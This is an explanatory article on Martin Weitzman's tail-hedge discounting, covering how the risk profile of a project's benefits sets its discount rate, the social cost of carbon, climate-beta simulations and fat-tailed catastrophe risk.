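# Weitzman's tail-hedge discounting and the value of preventing catastrophes

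## Why risk changes the discount rate

Tail-hedge discounting is a method for working out what a distant and uncertain benefit is worth today. The economist Martin Weitzman set it out in *Tail-Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013). If a government pays to keep one ton of carbon dioxide out of the air this year, the benefits will arrive over centuries, and nobody knows how large they will be. Weitzman asked what yearly rate the government should use to discount them.

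The usual rule in finance is to discount risky benefits at a higher rate than safe ones. Weitzman thought this rule could be badly misleading. Some investments still pay off when everything else has gone wrong. To that extent they work as insurance, which people value above its average payout. This reasoning rests on some standard economics of discounting, and it applies beyond carbon to any spending meant to prevent a catastrophe, including one caused by artificial intelligence.

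### A payoff 150 years away

A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit's present value falls for each year the benefit is delayed. At a rate r, one expected unit of benefit t years from now is worth exp(−rt) today, a figure called the discount factor. The usual justification for discounting is that the money could be invested elsewhere. If $28 invested now would grow to $1 million in 150 years, it makes little sense to spend more than $28 on a project that delivers $1 million at the same date with the same risk.

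The last condition matters because different investments earn very different returns. Weitzman used two real (after-inflation) rates of return. The equity rate, r_e, is the average return on all investment in the economy. He put it at 7% a year, roughly the long-run return on American shares. The risk-free rate, r_f, is the return on a safe investment. He put it at 1%, roughly what short-term US Treasury bills have paid.

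At a 7% discount rate, $1 million due in 150 years is worth about $28 today. At 1%, it is worth about $223,000, more than 8,000 times as much. Weitzman remarked that one can defend almost any conclusion about a very long-run project by picking a suitable rate.

### How the rate drives the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the value today of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US federal agencies began using such estimates in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Weitzman started from figures that a government working group published in 2010.

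The working group used three integrated assessment models, which each combine a simple model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. An analyst runs the model on a baseline path of population, growth and emissions and records consumption in every future period, then runs it again with one ton less emitted now and everything else unchanged. The difference in consumption in each period is the benefit of emitting one ton less. Because parts of the models are uncertain, the analyst repeats this many times and averages the benefits for each period. The SCC is the sum of those averages after discounting. The group averaged its results over the three models and five socioeconomic scenarios.

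Weitzman's paper lists the outcome at seven constant discount rates, in 2007 dollars per ton:

| Discount rate | SCC |
|---|---|
| 7% | $1 |
| 5% | $5 |
| 3% | $21 |
| 2.5% | $35 |
| 2% | $62 |
| 1.5% | $122 |
| 1% | $266 |

The working group preferred a 3% discount rate, which gives an SCC of $21, and also reported results at 2.5% and 5%. It had already raised its estimates by May 2013, but Weitzman kept the older ones for consistency. The SCC is still very sensitive to the discount rate. In these figures, lowering the rate from 3% to 2% nearly triples the SCC. Lowering it across the whole range raises the SCC 266-fold, far less than the 8,000-fold increase for harm 150 years away, because much of the harm occurs well before then.

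US agencies now have no common figure. In the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 rules for regulatory analysis, under which agencies report results at discount rates of 3% and 7%. These replace the 2023 rules, whose long-term rates fell from 2.0% to 1.1% for the most distant effects, according to a page from the American Economic Association. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, then told agencies that the occasions for putting a dollar value on emissions would be "few to none". Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that this step revoked a Biden-era figure of $190 a ton.

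In the 2010 calculation, the analyst averages the benefits across simulated futures before discounting them. Runs in which the world is rich and runs in which it is poor go into the same average, so the average doesn't show which runs produced the large benefits. If that difference matters, the discount rate has to account for it.

### What a risky benefit is worth

It does matter, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists describe this with marginal utility, the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption. In *Rare Disasters, Tail-Hedged Investments, and Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates* (2012), the working paper behind the 2013 article, Weitzman used the standard form

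U'(C) = C^(−η)

Here U' is marginal utility and C is effective consumption, which is everything that contributes to material well-being minus damage such as that from climate change. The exponent η is relative risk aversion, which sets how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer. Halving consumption doubles the value of an extra dollar if η = 1 and quadruples it if η = 2. In an earlier article, Weitzman wrote that economists commonly find values from 1 to 4 plausible.

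Consumption (C) is measured after subtracting climate damage, so a future with flourishing industry and a ruined climate can count as poor.

Now take a small project that costs h today and pays an uncertain benefit B at time t. Paying for it lowers well-being today by U'(C₀) × h, where C₀ is consumption now. In any particular future, the benefit raises well-being by U'(C) × B. Neither C nor B is known in advance, so the planner multiplies the two in each possible future and averages the products, weighting each by its probability. Economists write this average as E[U'(C)B]. One more markdown applies, exp(−ρt), where ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which people discount future well-being merely because it comes later. The project is exactly worth its cost when

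U'(C₀) × h = exp(−ρt) × E[U'(C)B]

and dividing both sides by U'(C₀) gives the pricing rule:

value today = exp(−ρt) × E[U'(C)B] / U'(C₀)

We calculate the discount rate for money only after applying this rule, which doesn't use one. The rate is the r that makes exp(−rt) × E[B] equal to the value just found. It is a convenient summary of how the benefits vary with people's need for them.

The average of a product splits into two parts:

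E[U'(C)B] = E[U'(C)] × E[B] + cov(U'(C), B)

The first part is what the project would contribute if its benefits were unrelated to how rich people turn out to be. The second part, the covariance, adjusts for risk. It is negative when benefits tend to arrive in good times, when marginal utility is low, and positive when they tend to arrive in bad times. A project's uncertainty therefore affects its discount rate only through this covariance. A benefit that depends on a coin toss unrelated to the economy has a covariance of zero, so it deserves the same rate as a certain benefit.

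The rule holds only for projects too small to change C noticeably, and Weitzman acknowledged that many climate investments may be large. He answered that after a society has made the large investments, it still has to price the next small one.

### Three projects with the same expected benefit

Suppose that in 50 years the world will be in one of two equally likely states. Consumption will be three times today's level in the rich state and the same as today in the poor state. Let η = 2 and, for simplicity, ρ = 0. An extra dollar is then worth one ninth as much in the rich state as it is today, and the same as today in the poor state.

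Three projects each have an expected benefit of $100. The first pays $100 whatever happens. The second pays in proportion to consumption, so it pays $150 in the rich state and $50 in the poor one. The third pays $50 in the rich state and $150 in the poor one.

| Project | Pays if rich | Pays if poor | Value today | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $100 | $100 | $55.56 | 1.2% |
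| Follows the economy | $150 | $50 | $33.33 | 2.2% |
| Hedge | $50 | $150 | $77.78 | 0.5% |

The value of the hedge, for instance, is ½ × $50 × 1/9 plus ½ × $150 × 1, or $77.78. It is worth more than twice as much as the second project, though an analyst who looked only at average benefits could not tell the two apart. Nearly all of its value comes from the poor state. (A pure time preference of 1% a year would add one percentage point to every rate and leave the order alone.)

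Even the steady project has a positive discount rate, because people will on average be richer in 50 years and a dollar will on average matter less to them. This part of discounting doesn't depend on the project's risk.

### Market rates or ethical rates

One can put numbers into this framework by choosing ρ and η directly, or by taking r_f and r_e from financial markets, on the view that investors' behavior already reflects their impatience and their fear of risk. Weitzman used market rates in 2013 and noted that others had vigorously challenged this approach. Chief among them was Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government and held that a planner should treat all generations equally, which puts ρ close to zero. Weitzman (2007) wrote in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* that Stern's values produced a rate of 1.4%, against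 about 6% from values he thought most economists would accept. Over a century, that gap changes the present value of a benefit a hundredfold. William Cline had argued for a similarly low rate, 1.5%, some fifteen years earlier. Weitzman objected that Stern's values, taken literally, imply that people should save nearly all their income, which nobody does. He also allowed that markets may be a poor guide to the weight owed to one's great-grandchildren, who do not trade in them.

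### Beta and the standard formula

With market rates in hand, the remaining task is to place a given project somewhere on the scale they define. Finance does this with beta (β), the percentage change in a project's benefits that goes with a 1% change in total consumption. The standard formula, which comes from the capital asset pricing model, is

r = r_f + β × (r_e − r_f)

With Weitzman's figures this is 1% plus six percentage points for each unit of beta.

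When β = 1, benefits rise and fall in step with the economy, and the discount rate is 7%. An expected $1,000 a century from now is then worth about 91 cents today. When β = 0, benefits are unrelated to the economy, the rate is 1%, and the same $1,000 is worth $368. Weitzman saw some consensus among economists on these two cases, but only a vaguer sense that projects between them should get intermediate rates. The formula gives a project with β = 0.5 a rate of 4%, which makes the $1,000 worth $18.

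A project with a negative beta is a hedge, meaning its benefits are larger when people are poorer. Its discount rate is below the risk-free rate and, with these figures, falls below zero when beta is less than about −0.17. At β = −0.5 the rate is −2%, so a future benefit is worth more today than the amount expected later. Households value fire insurance in the same way. They pay more in premiums than they expect to collect because the money would come when they had lost a house. If cutting emissions had a beta like that, this alone would justify a low discount rate, a case Weitzman called "almost too easy". Whether it does is disputed, and he set out to defend low rates for the distant future even where benefits tend to rise with consumption.

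The formula is also less general than its wide use suggests. It follows exactly from the pricing rule if a project's benefits vary as consumption raised to the power β and if growth is independent from year to year and lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The three projects above break the lognormal condition because they face only two possible futures, which differ sharply. For the hedge, which has a beta of −1, the formula would give a rate of about 0.15%, while the pricing rule gives 0.5%. Weitzman thought the bell curve makes disasters far too rare for this kind of work.

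Analysts commonly apply a project's discount rate to every year of its life. If beta is one half, they use 4% for benefits next year and 4% for benefits in three centuries. Weitzman argued against this constant rate. He replaced beta with a related measure, gamma, which is the share of a project's expected benefits that moves in proportion to consumption. For any gamma between zero and one, he obtained a rate that falls as the horizon lengthens.

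## Weitzman's formula and what it assumes

Gamma depends on how much benefit a project yields when consumption collapses, so Weitzman began by sorting investments on that basis. Let E[B | C] be a project's expected benefit at some future date if consumption is then C. In the 2012 working paper, Weitzman called a project tail-hedged if E[B | C] stays above zero as C falls toward zero, and tail-exposed if E[B | C] falls to zero too. A shopping mall is tail-exposed because it earns almost nothing when its customers have almost no money. A stockpile of vaccines is tail-hedged if it would still save lives in a ruined economy.

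The test concerns an average, so a tail-hedged project may provide no benefits in a particular disaster. It also doesn't have to provide more benefits in bad times than in good ones. Even a project whose benefits depend on a coin toss passes. Weitzman thought cutting emissions passes too. He reasoned that if consumption ever became extremely low, catastrophic climate damage would probably be the cause, and past cuts in emissions would then do some good.

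### Splitting the benefit

He assumed that the benefit at any date has two parts:

B = A + bC

A is a random amount that has nothing to do with how rich people are. The other part, bC, is proportional to consumption, and b is positive. As a possible example of A, Weitzman suggested the preservation of life, if its value does not depend on income. Gamma, the proportional part's share of the expected benefit, is then

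γ = b × E[C] / E[B]

The remaining share, 1 − γ, comes from A. For a given level of consumption, the expected benefit is therefore

E[B | C] = E[B] × (1 − γ + γ × C/E[C])

As C falls toward zero, the last term vanishes, leaving (1 − γ) × E[B] as the floor under the project's benefits. With γ = 1/2, people can still expect half the average benefit in the worst disaster. With γ = 1, there is no floor, and the project is tail-exposed.

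### From two parts to one rate

The pricing rule values a benefit at exp(−ρt) × E[U'(C)B] / U'(C₀), and we can apply it to each part separately.

Because A is independent of C, E[U'(C)A] equals E[U'(C)] × E[A]. One expected unit of A at date t is therefore worth exp(−ρt) × E[U'(C)] / U'(C₀) today. A certain unit at date t has the same price, exp(−r_f t).

One expected unit of the proportional part is worth exp(−ρt) × E[U'(C)C] / (U'(C₀) × E[C]). This equals exp(−r_e t), the price per expected unit of a small share of the economy's total consumption at date t.

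Both rates are the same at every horizon because Weitzman assumed that each year's growth is an independent draw from one distribution. If G is consumption in one year divided by consumption the year before, then

exp(−r_f) = exp(−ρ) × E[G^(−η)]

exp(−r_e) = exp(−ρ) × E[G^(1−η)] / E[G]

and the discount factor for t years is the one-year factor raised to the power t.

Each expected unit of the project's benefit contains 1 − γ units of the independent part and γ units of the proportional part. Adding their values gives the formula, in which r_t is the rate for a benefit at date t:

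exp(−r_t t) = (1 − γ) exp(−r_f t) + γ exp(−r_e t)

The standard approach averages the two rates. This formula averages the two discount factors. Over short periods it makes no difference, because exp(−rt) is then close to 1 − rt, and r_t starts at (1 − γ)r_f + γr_e, the standard formula with γ in place of beta. Over long periods the equity term shrinks to almost nothing, which leaves approximately

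r_t ≈ r_f − ln(1 − γ)/t

The logarithm is negative, so the rate is above r_f, but the gap closes as t grows.

### A benefit due in a century

If γ = 1/2, the discount factor for a benefit due in 100 years is the average of 0.368 (the factor at 1%) and 0.0009 (the factor at 7%). That average is 0.184, which corresponds to a yearly rate of 1.7%. The standard approach would use 4% throughout and get a factor of 0.018. An expected $1,000 is therefore worth $184 instead of $18, and all but 46 cents of the $184 comes from the half of the benefit that is independent of the economy.

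The reason is that consumption a century from now is much harder to predict than consumption next year. A promised benefit that doesn't depend on future consumption gains value at 6% a year relative to one that does, or about 400-fold over the century. In Weitzman's model, consumption in the very distant future almost always ends up far below its average, because a few enormous booms raise that average. People who fear poverty will therefore pay a lot for benefits that don't depend on a boom.

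Weitzman computed the rates for a range of gammas:

| γ | Now | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 1/2 | 4% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/3 | 5% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 5/6 | 6% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Whether there is any floor matters a great deal for the very distant future. Even if only 1% of the expected benefit is independent of consumption, the rate falls to about 2.5% after 300 years, whereas with no floor it stays at 7% forever.

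Three climate modelers then reran the government's 2010 calculation for him with these falling rates. At γ = 1/3, where the rate starts at the official 3%, the SCC was $183 a ton, compared with the official $21. At γ = 1/2 it was $140. Even at γ = 5/6, where the rate starts at 6%, it was $45.

These results are less informative than they might seem. Because the formula averages discount factors, the SCC should be a weighted average of its values at 1% and 7%, that is, (1 − γ) × $266 + γ × $1. This shortcut reproduces all of Weitzman's figures to within $7. Each figure is therefore roughly the SCC at the risk-free rate times the share of benefits one believes to be independent of consumption.

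### Where gamma comes from

In principle, γ comes from a regression of benefits on consumption. But that would take many observations of both for the same date, and history supplies only one. Weitzman instead worked backward from the near-term rate, r₀, that people already use for a project:

γ = (r₀ − r_f) / (r_e − r_f)

He called the result the "revealed gamma". The working group's 3% gives (3 − 1)/(7 − 1), or 1/3.

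This works only if people chose their rate with the project's risk in mind, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did. In *A theory of rational short-termism with uncertain betas* (2013), Christian Gollier, a Toulouse economist who had written with Weitzman on discounting, quoted US government guidance from 2003 that justified a 3% rate as roughly the return on long-term government debt. Someone who uses 3% for that reason is treating it as a nearly safe rate and has expressed no view about γ. Gollier also writes in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* that most public and private institutions use a rate that hardly varies with the project's risk.

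For public investments with no private counterpart, Weitzman proposed starting at γ = 0.5, mainly to "get a conversation going". In the working paper, he had guessed that γ would be close to 1 for a nationalized transport or energy company and close to 0 for repairing the ozone layer or improving public health. He did not think anyone knew the value for cutting emissions.

For a benefit a century away, raising γ from 1/3 to 2/3 increases the discount rate only from 1.4% to 2.1%, but it halves the benefit's present value.

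If people are unsure about γ but expect the same benefit whatever its value, they can use its average, because the discount factor is linear in γ. But Gollier found that when benefits vary as consumption to the power β, and β is unknown, the proper discount rate usually rises with the horizon. If β is high, the expected benefits are larger but riskier. At long horizons these cases make up most of the expected benefit, and they call for a high discount rate.

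### Independence is a weak kind of insurance

Weitzman introduced cutting emissions as an investment that pays more when climate damage is high, but his formula leaves this out. The benefit in the formula has two parts: A, which is unrelated to consumption, and bC, which rises with it. The expected benefit is therefore lowest in a disaster, and the discount rate never drops below the risk-free rate, r_f. Weitzman deliberately excluded a negative beta because it would have made low rates too easy to defend.

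Anyone who fully accepts the insurance story should therefore think his rates too high. With γ = −1/2, for example, the same algebra gives a rate that starts at −2%, reaches 0.6% after a century and approaches 1% from below. (This is only a rough guide, because a straight line with a negative slope implies negative benefits in very rich futures.)

*Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman 2013) uses the term "tail-hedge" more loosely. In its model, abatement raises future consumption by a fixed percentage, so the benefit approaches zero as consumption does. This makes abatement a tail-exposed investment with γ = 1 under the 2012 definition. It can still be very valuable, because marginal utility rises faster than the benefit shrinks when η is above 1. But that argument concerns how bad the worst outcomes could be, and it doesn't support a discount rate that falls with time.

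### A different curve gives a constant rate

Suppose that benefits are proportional to C^β, times some unrelated noise. If β is above zero, they vanish when consumption does, so the project is tail-exposed. Applying the pricing rule, with independent growth from year to year, gives

r = ρ + ln E[G^β] − ln E[G^(β−η)]

This expression does not contain t, so the rate is the same for next year as for three centuries from now. Weitzman showed this before turning to the tail-hedged case. With lognormal growth, the expression reduces to the standard formula, and Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) noted in *The climate beta* that the rate then changes with the horizon only if beta does.

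In ordinary times the two forms are almost impossible to tell apart. Compare a project with γ = 1/2 to one with β = 1/2, taking each project's benefit at expected consumption as 100:

| Consumption, as a share of its expected level | Benefit with γ = 1/2 | Benefit with β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95 | 95 |
| 50% | 75 | 71 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 10 |

Data from normal booms and recessions would not show which curve is right. Yet for a benefit a century away, the first project should be discounted at 1.7% and the second, by the standard formula, at 4%. The resulting tenfold difference in value depends on how the projects would perform in conditions nobody has observed.

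The argument only requires that E[B | C] never drop below some fixed share s of E[B], even if the relationship isn't a straight line. The benefit is then worth at least s × exp(−r_f t) × E[B], so the rate can be no higher than r_f − ln(s)/t, which also falls to r_f as t grows. A critic of the formula therefore has to argue that E[B | C] can drop below any fixed share of E[B].

### The floor has to keep up with the economy

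Gollier criticized the assumption that the floor is a fixed share of the expected benefit. This assumption is stronger than the definition of tail-hedged, which requires only that the floor be above zero at each date. If A stays at the same average amount forever while bC grows with the economy, the project is still tail-hedged, but A makes up a shrinking share of the expected benefit and γ approaches 1.

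Gollier argued that γ stays constant only if someone keeps rebalancing the project, like a portfolio, away from the economy and toward the safe asset. He found that without this rebalancing, the discount rate usually rises with time. He therefore objected to an official Norwegian report of 2012 that relied on Weitzman's result to justify falling rates for public projects in general.

Gollier's conclusion depends on his numbers, in which growth of 2% a year far exceeds a risk premium of about 0.3 percentage points. With Weitzman's six-point premium, the rate still falls, though much less. If γ is 1/2 today, A stays the same on average and the economy grows at 2%, the rate falls from 4% now to 3.1% after a century and levels off at 3%. An expected $1,000 a century away is then worth about $45 today, compared with $18 at a constant 4% and $184 under Weitzman's formula.

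So the low rates require a benefit that grows with expected consumption but doesn't depend on what consumption turns out to be, which is an odd combination. If richer societies value saved lives more highly, for instance, the value of those lives will grow. But it will also be lower in futures where people end up poor, so some of it belongs in bC.

### The gap between the two market rates

The rates fall steeply only because 1% and 7% are so far apart, and the standard model of growth doesn't produce such a gap. With η = 2.5 and normally distributed growth, Weitzman calculated a risk-free rate of 4.8% and a premium of 0.4 percentage points. With those figures and γ = 1/2, the discount rate would be 5.0% both today and in a century.

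Weitzman closed the gap by assuming that growth has a fatter tail of disasters, just fat enough to yield 1% and 7%. He argued that a suitable distribution must exist but did not write one down. This is a reasonable way to explain market prices, though it means that the formula reflects whatever investors believe or fear about disasters. Whether governments should adopt the same premium is a separate question. Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2023) found that economic experts recommend adjusting public discount rates for risk, but by much less than financial markets do for private investments.

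### Low-gamma rates on high-gamma benefits

The recalculated carbon figures have another problem. In the three climate models, a given amount of warming destroys the same percentage of consumption however high consumption turns out to be, so the benefits of cutting emissions are proportional to consumption and γ is close to 1. Weitzman observed in the working paper that modelers had adopted this assumption without much thought, and that consistency might require them to discount at 7%. At that rate, the SCC would be $1.

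The $183 comes from applying rates meant for γ = 1/3 to those same benefits. The official $21 has a similar flaw, because it uses a rate of 3% rather than 7%. The higher figure is defensible if the models have the average benefits right and are wrong only about how the benefits move with consumption. That may be so, but the recalculation provides no evidence for it. Weitzman suggested that modelers state how much of the damage is a fraction of expected consumption and how much is a fraction of actual consumption, then choose a matching discount rate. Until someone does this, the $183 is best read as an illustration of how much the estimate depends on γ.

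### Uncertain interest rates are a separate argument

Economists already had another case for falling discount rates. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, imagined a decision that people must make just before they learn what capital will earn from then on. Suppose that the return will be either 1% or 7% forever, with equal chances. Averaging the two discount factors for a century gives 0.184 and a rate of 1.7%, exactly as in the worked case above, except that the one half is now a probability. (In general the probabilities need an adjustment for marginal utility, which the authors supplied.)

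The cause is different, however. In the interest-rate argument, the project's payoff is safe and people don't know the return on capital. In the tail-hedge formula, people know both rates, and the project's benefit is a mixture of two kinds. The interest-rate argument also requires changes in the return on capital to last. Gollier showed that if returns vary independently from year to year, the discount rate for the future should be constant. The tail-hedge formula works even when growth varies independently from year to year. Weitzman used the interest-rate argument as an analogy for his formula but warned that it was not rigorous.

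Evidence that interest rates drift for decades would therefore strengthen the older argument but would not help us estimate γ. Uncertainty about growth can even make the discount rate for risky projects rise with the horizon. Gollier (2012), in *Term structures of discount rates for risky investments*, found that when people are unsure of the economy's long-run growth, the risk-free rate falls with the horizon but the risk premium rises. The combined rate falls only for projects whose beta is below half of η. If η = 2, a project that moves one for one with the economy has a beta of 1, which is exactly at that threshold.

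## Does cutting emissions insure against catastrophe?

The beta of emissions cuts depends on why people might end up poor. If the climate turns out worse than expected, people will be poorer and past cuts will be worth more to them, so beta is negative. If the economy grows slowly instead, people will burn less fuel and own less that a hotter climate could damage, so past cuts will be worth less and beta is positive.

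Economists have defended both accounts. According to Dietz and colleagues, Richard Howarth suggested a negative beta in 2003 without analyzing it in detail, and Maria Sandsmark and Haakon Vennemo built the first explicit model in 2007. The only uncertain quantity in their model was the damage from a given amount of warming, which more or less guaranteed a negative beta. William Nordhaus reported the opposite in 2011. In his simulations, the hottest futures were richer on average.

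Weitzman described both accounts in 2013 and didn't claim to know which was right. He thought the answer depended on which outcomes one considers. Uncertainty about growth is probably much larger than uncertainty about climate damage among ordinary outcomes, but climate damage might be extreme enough to dominate among the worst ones.

### Both accounts in one small model

Dietz and colleagues reproduced both results in a model with only a few equations. Let Y be economic output before climate damage. Emissions are proportional to output, and warming is proportional to total emissions. Damage D is the share of output lost, and is proportional to warming raised to a power k. In most estimates k is above 1, so each further degree does more harm than the last. Consumption is proportional to Y × (1 − D).

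If only Y is uncertain, the harm from one more ton is roughly proportional to Y^k. One factor of Y appears because damage is a share of output. The other k − 1 appear because a richer world is hotter, and extra warming does more harm in a hotter world. As long as damage is small, consumption is almost proportional to Y, so beta is about k. With k = 2, people who are 1% richer gain about 2% more from each ton avoided.

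Now suppose growth is certain, only the harmfulness of warming is uncertain, and expected damage is 5% of output. If warming proves 1% more harmful than expected, avoiding a ton of emissions is worth 1% more, while consumption is about 0.053% lower. Beta, the ratio of the two changes, is about −19.

The beta of −19 does not settle the question, because it is this large only when consumption barely moves. When growth and damage are both uncertain and unrelated, the overall beta is roughly an average of 2 (for growth) and −19 (for damage), weighted by how much each contributes to the variance of log consumption. Climate damage would have to supply nearly a tenth of that variance to bring the overall beta down to zero.

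Beta also depends on the assumption that damage is a share of output. If a given amount of warming instead destroys a fixed sum regardless of how rich people are, the first factor of Y disappears and the growth account gives a beta of about k − 1.

### Fifty thousand runs of DICE

To find out which effect is larger, Dietz and colleagues used DICE, Nordhaus's integrated assessment model and one of the three behind the US government's 2010 estimates. They ran it 50,000 times, drawing ten inputs at random for each run. Five concerned the economy: trend productivity growth, temporary productivity shocks, population, the rate at which production becomes less carbon-intensive, and the cost of clean technology. Two concerned the climate: how much carbon the oceans and living things absorb, and climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The last three concerned damage.

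For each run, they compared consumption with and without a billion tons of carbon dioxide removed from emissions in 2015. Then, for each future year, they regressed the logarithm of the benefit on the logarithm of consumption. The slope is the beta for that year. With emissions close to business as usual, they obtained:

| Uncertain inputs | 2025 | 2065 | 2115 | 2165 | 2215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
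| Productivity shocks only | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Shocks and climate sensitivity | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Shocks and severity of damage at high temperatures | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Shocks and how far damage scales with income | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| All ten | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Beta is close to 1 for about a century and then falls by half. This result is driven by productivity shocks, whose size Dietz and colleagues estimated from American and British data for 1820 to 2010. Of the other nine inputs, only climate sensitivity lowers beta much by itself. In a second scenario, with deep emissions cuts, beta stays between 0.9 and 1 because less warming means less uncertainty about damage. Abatement therefore looks more like insurance when the world has done little of it.

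The simulations included catastrophic possibilities. Climate sensitivity had a fat tail, meaning that its probability falls only slowly at very high values. One term in the damage formula rose with the seventh power of temperature, and its uncertain coefficient ranged up to a very severe damage function that Weitzman had proposed. Making that coefficient uncertain raised beta slightly. When damage rises more steeply, the emissions from economic growth also do more harm, and in these runs that effect outweighed the insurance effect.

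The assumption that damage scales with income is less secure. Dietz and colleagues allowed for anything from damage that stays fixed as income grows to damage that rises more than proportionally, but centered the range on proportional damage. They relied on one study, which used a different integrated assessment model, and called the evidence very thin. In their small model, switching to fixed damage lowers the growth-driven beta by one. If the same were true in DICE, most of the positive beta would disappear.

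A regression over 50,000 runs also mostly reflects ordinary outcomes, where Weitzman expected growth to dominate. Dietz and colleagues found that log benefits and log consumption lie along a straight line at any given date. Benefits therefore follow a power curve and have no floor, so abatement in their version of DICE is tail-exposed. This result is useful for understanding DICE but is weak evidence about a real collapse, which nobody has data on.

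Even with a beta of 1, the discount rate depends on how one estimates the risk premium. Using the premium that investors have earned on American shares puts the rate about five percentage points above the risk-free rate. Using the volatility of consumption in the simulations, with η = 2, puts it only 0.2 points above. Dietz and colleagues leaned toward the market figure, on the grounds that the simulations leave out important kinds of uncertainty.

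### A higher rate can go with a higher value

Dietz and colleagues argued that a positive beta usually makes cutting emissions more worthwhile, because beta affects the size of the expected benefits as well as the discount rate.

Suppose that benefits are proportional to C^β and that log consumption grows at an average rate μ with yearly variance σ². The expected benefit then grows at βμ + ½β²σ² a year, while the discount rate is r_f + βησ². The value today of a benefit at date t is therefore proportional to

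exp[(−r_f + β(μ − ησ²) + ½β²σ²) × t]

The present value of a project's benefits increases with its β whenever β is greater than η − μ/σ², where η is relative risk aversion and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of annual consumption growth. In the US over the past century, μ was about 2% and σ about 4%, so with η = 2 the threshold is about −10.5, and almost any project has a β above that.

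A project with a beta of 1 is worth nearly six times as much as one with a beta of 0 if both would bring the same benefit at today's level of consumption and the benefit is a century away. Its discount rate is 0.32 percentage points higher, but its expected benefit grows 2.08 percentage points faster.

The comparison reverses if the risk premium is large. With a premium of five points, the second project loses about 2.9 points a year relative to the first and is worth about a twentieth as much after a century. Dietz and colleagues checked their result with η = 10, which gives a premium of 1.6 points, still below the growth rate. But the market premium they favored for discounting is well above the growth rate. Their claim that a higher beta raises the value of abatement is therefore inconsistent with their preference for market premiums.

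Prest (2023), in *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta*, reached a similar conclusion using GIVE, a newer integrated assessment model designed to carry uncertainty through every stage of the calculation. Beta in GIVE is about 0.9 and η is 1.24. Growth uncertainty is persistent, so an economy that grows slowly for decades may continue to. As a result, the risk-adjusted discount rate rises with the horizon, reaching 2.7 percentage points above the risk-free rate by 2300. Yet GIVE's central estimate of the SCC is $185 a ton, almost the same as the $183 Weitzman got from a falling rate.

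In Prest's formula, uncertainty about growth multiplies the value of a benefit at date t by

exp[½(β − η)² × σ_t² × t²]

where σ_t is the uncertainty in the average growth rate up to that date. The multiplier is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if β = η. In GIVE it adds about 10% to the value of damage in 2150 and about a third by 2300. Prest criticized analysts who raise the discount rate for risk but leave expected damages as they were. The 2023 version of DICE adds 3.6 points to the discount rate, from an assumed beta of 0.6 and a market premium of six points, without a matching increase in damages.

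Prest also found that a lower beta generally lowers the SCC, even for damage in 2300, unless beta is already below about −1.3. But this threshold includes the logarithm of current consumption in dollars, so measuring consumption in thousands of dollars would change it. Holding today's damage per ton fixed removes that term. Using Prest's other figures, the threshold for 2300 is then about 0.7, which is within the plausible range for beta.

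Whether abatement deserves a low discount rate is a separate question from whether it is very valuable. Lowering beta because damage depends less on income also requires recalculating the expected damage, which will often be smaller in a growing economy.

### How much a rare disaster can weigh

Both the regression and the formulas above assume fairly well-behaved uncertainty. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman stripped the problem down to two possible futures to see what a very unlikely disaster could do. Consumption is normal with probability 1 − p and catastrophically low with probability p. Cutting emissions by one ton raises consumption by the same small percentage in either case. Then

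SCC = K × [(1 − p) × C_normal^(1−η) + p × C_disaster^(1−η)]

where K collects time preference, current marginal utility and the effect of one ton. The exponent is 1 − η because the benefit shrinks in proportion to consumption while marginal utility grows as C^(−η).

Set normal consumption at 1 and the chance of disaster at 1%. The SCC, as a multiple of what it would be with no disaster, is:

| Consumption in the disaster | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
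|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.99 | 101 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 10.99 | 10,001 |

A 1% chance of losing half of all consumption hardly changes the SCC. With η = 2, a 1% chance of disaster doubles the SCC only if consumption falls by 99%, and a fall of 99.9% multiplies it elevenfold. The result is extremely sensitive to η and to the depth of the disaster, and nobody can measure either well at such low levels of consumption.

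Weitzman then let the disaster become both worse and less likely. The SCC stays finite if the probability falls fast enough as the disaster gets worse, but grows without limit if the tail is fat. For example, suppose η = 2 and the probability is inversely proportional to the square of −ln C_disaster, starting from 1% at a consumption of 0.01, where the disaster adds an amount equal to the normal SCC. At a consumption of 0.0001, the probability is only 0.25%, but the disaster adds 25 times the normal SCC. At 0.00000001, it adds 62,500 times. Weitzman called the infinite limit a form of the "dismal theorem".

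Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are hard to rule out because past experience provides little information about extremes. Scientists must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and their uncertainty about that spread makes the tail fatter. Drawing on 22 studies of climate sensitivity and allowing for greenhouse gases released by warming soils, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1% if the world responded only gradually. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

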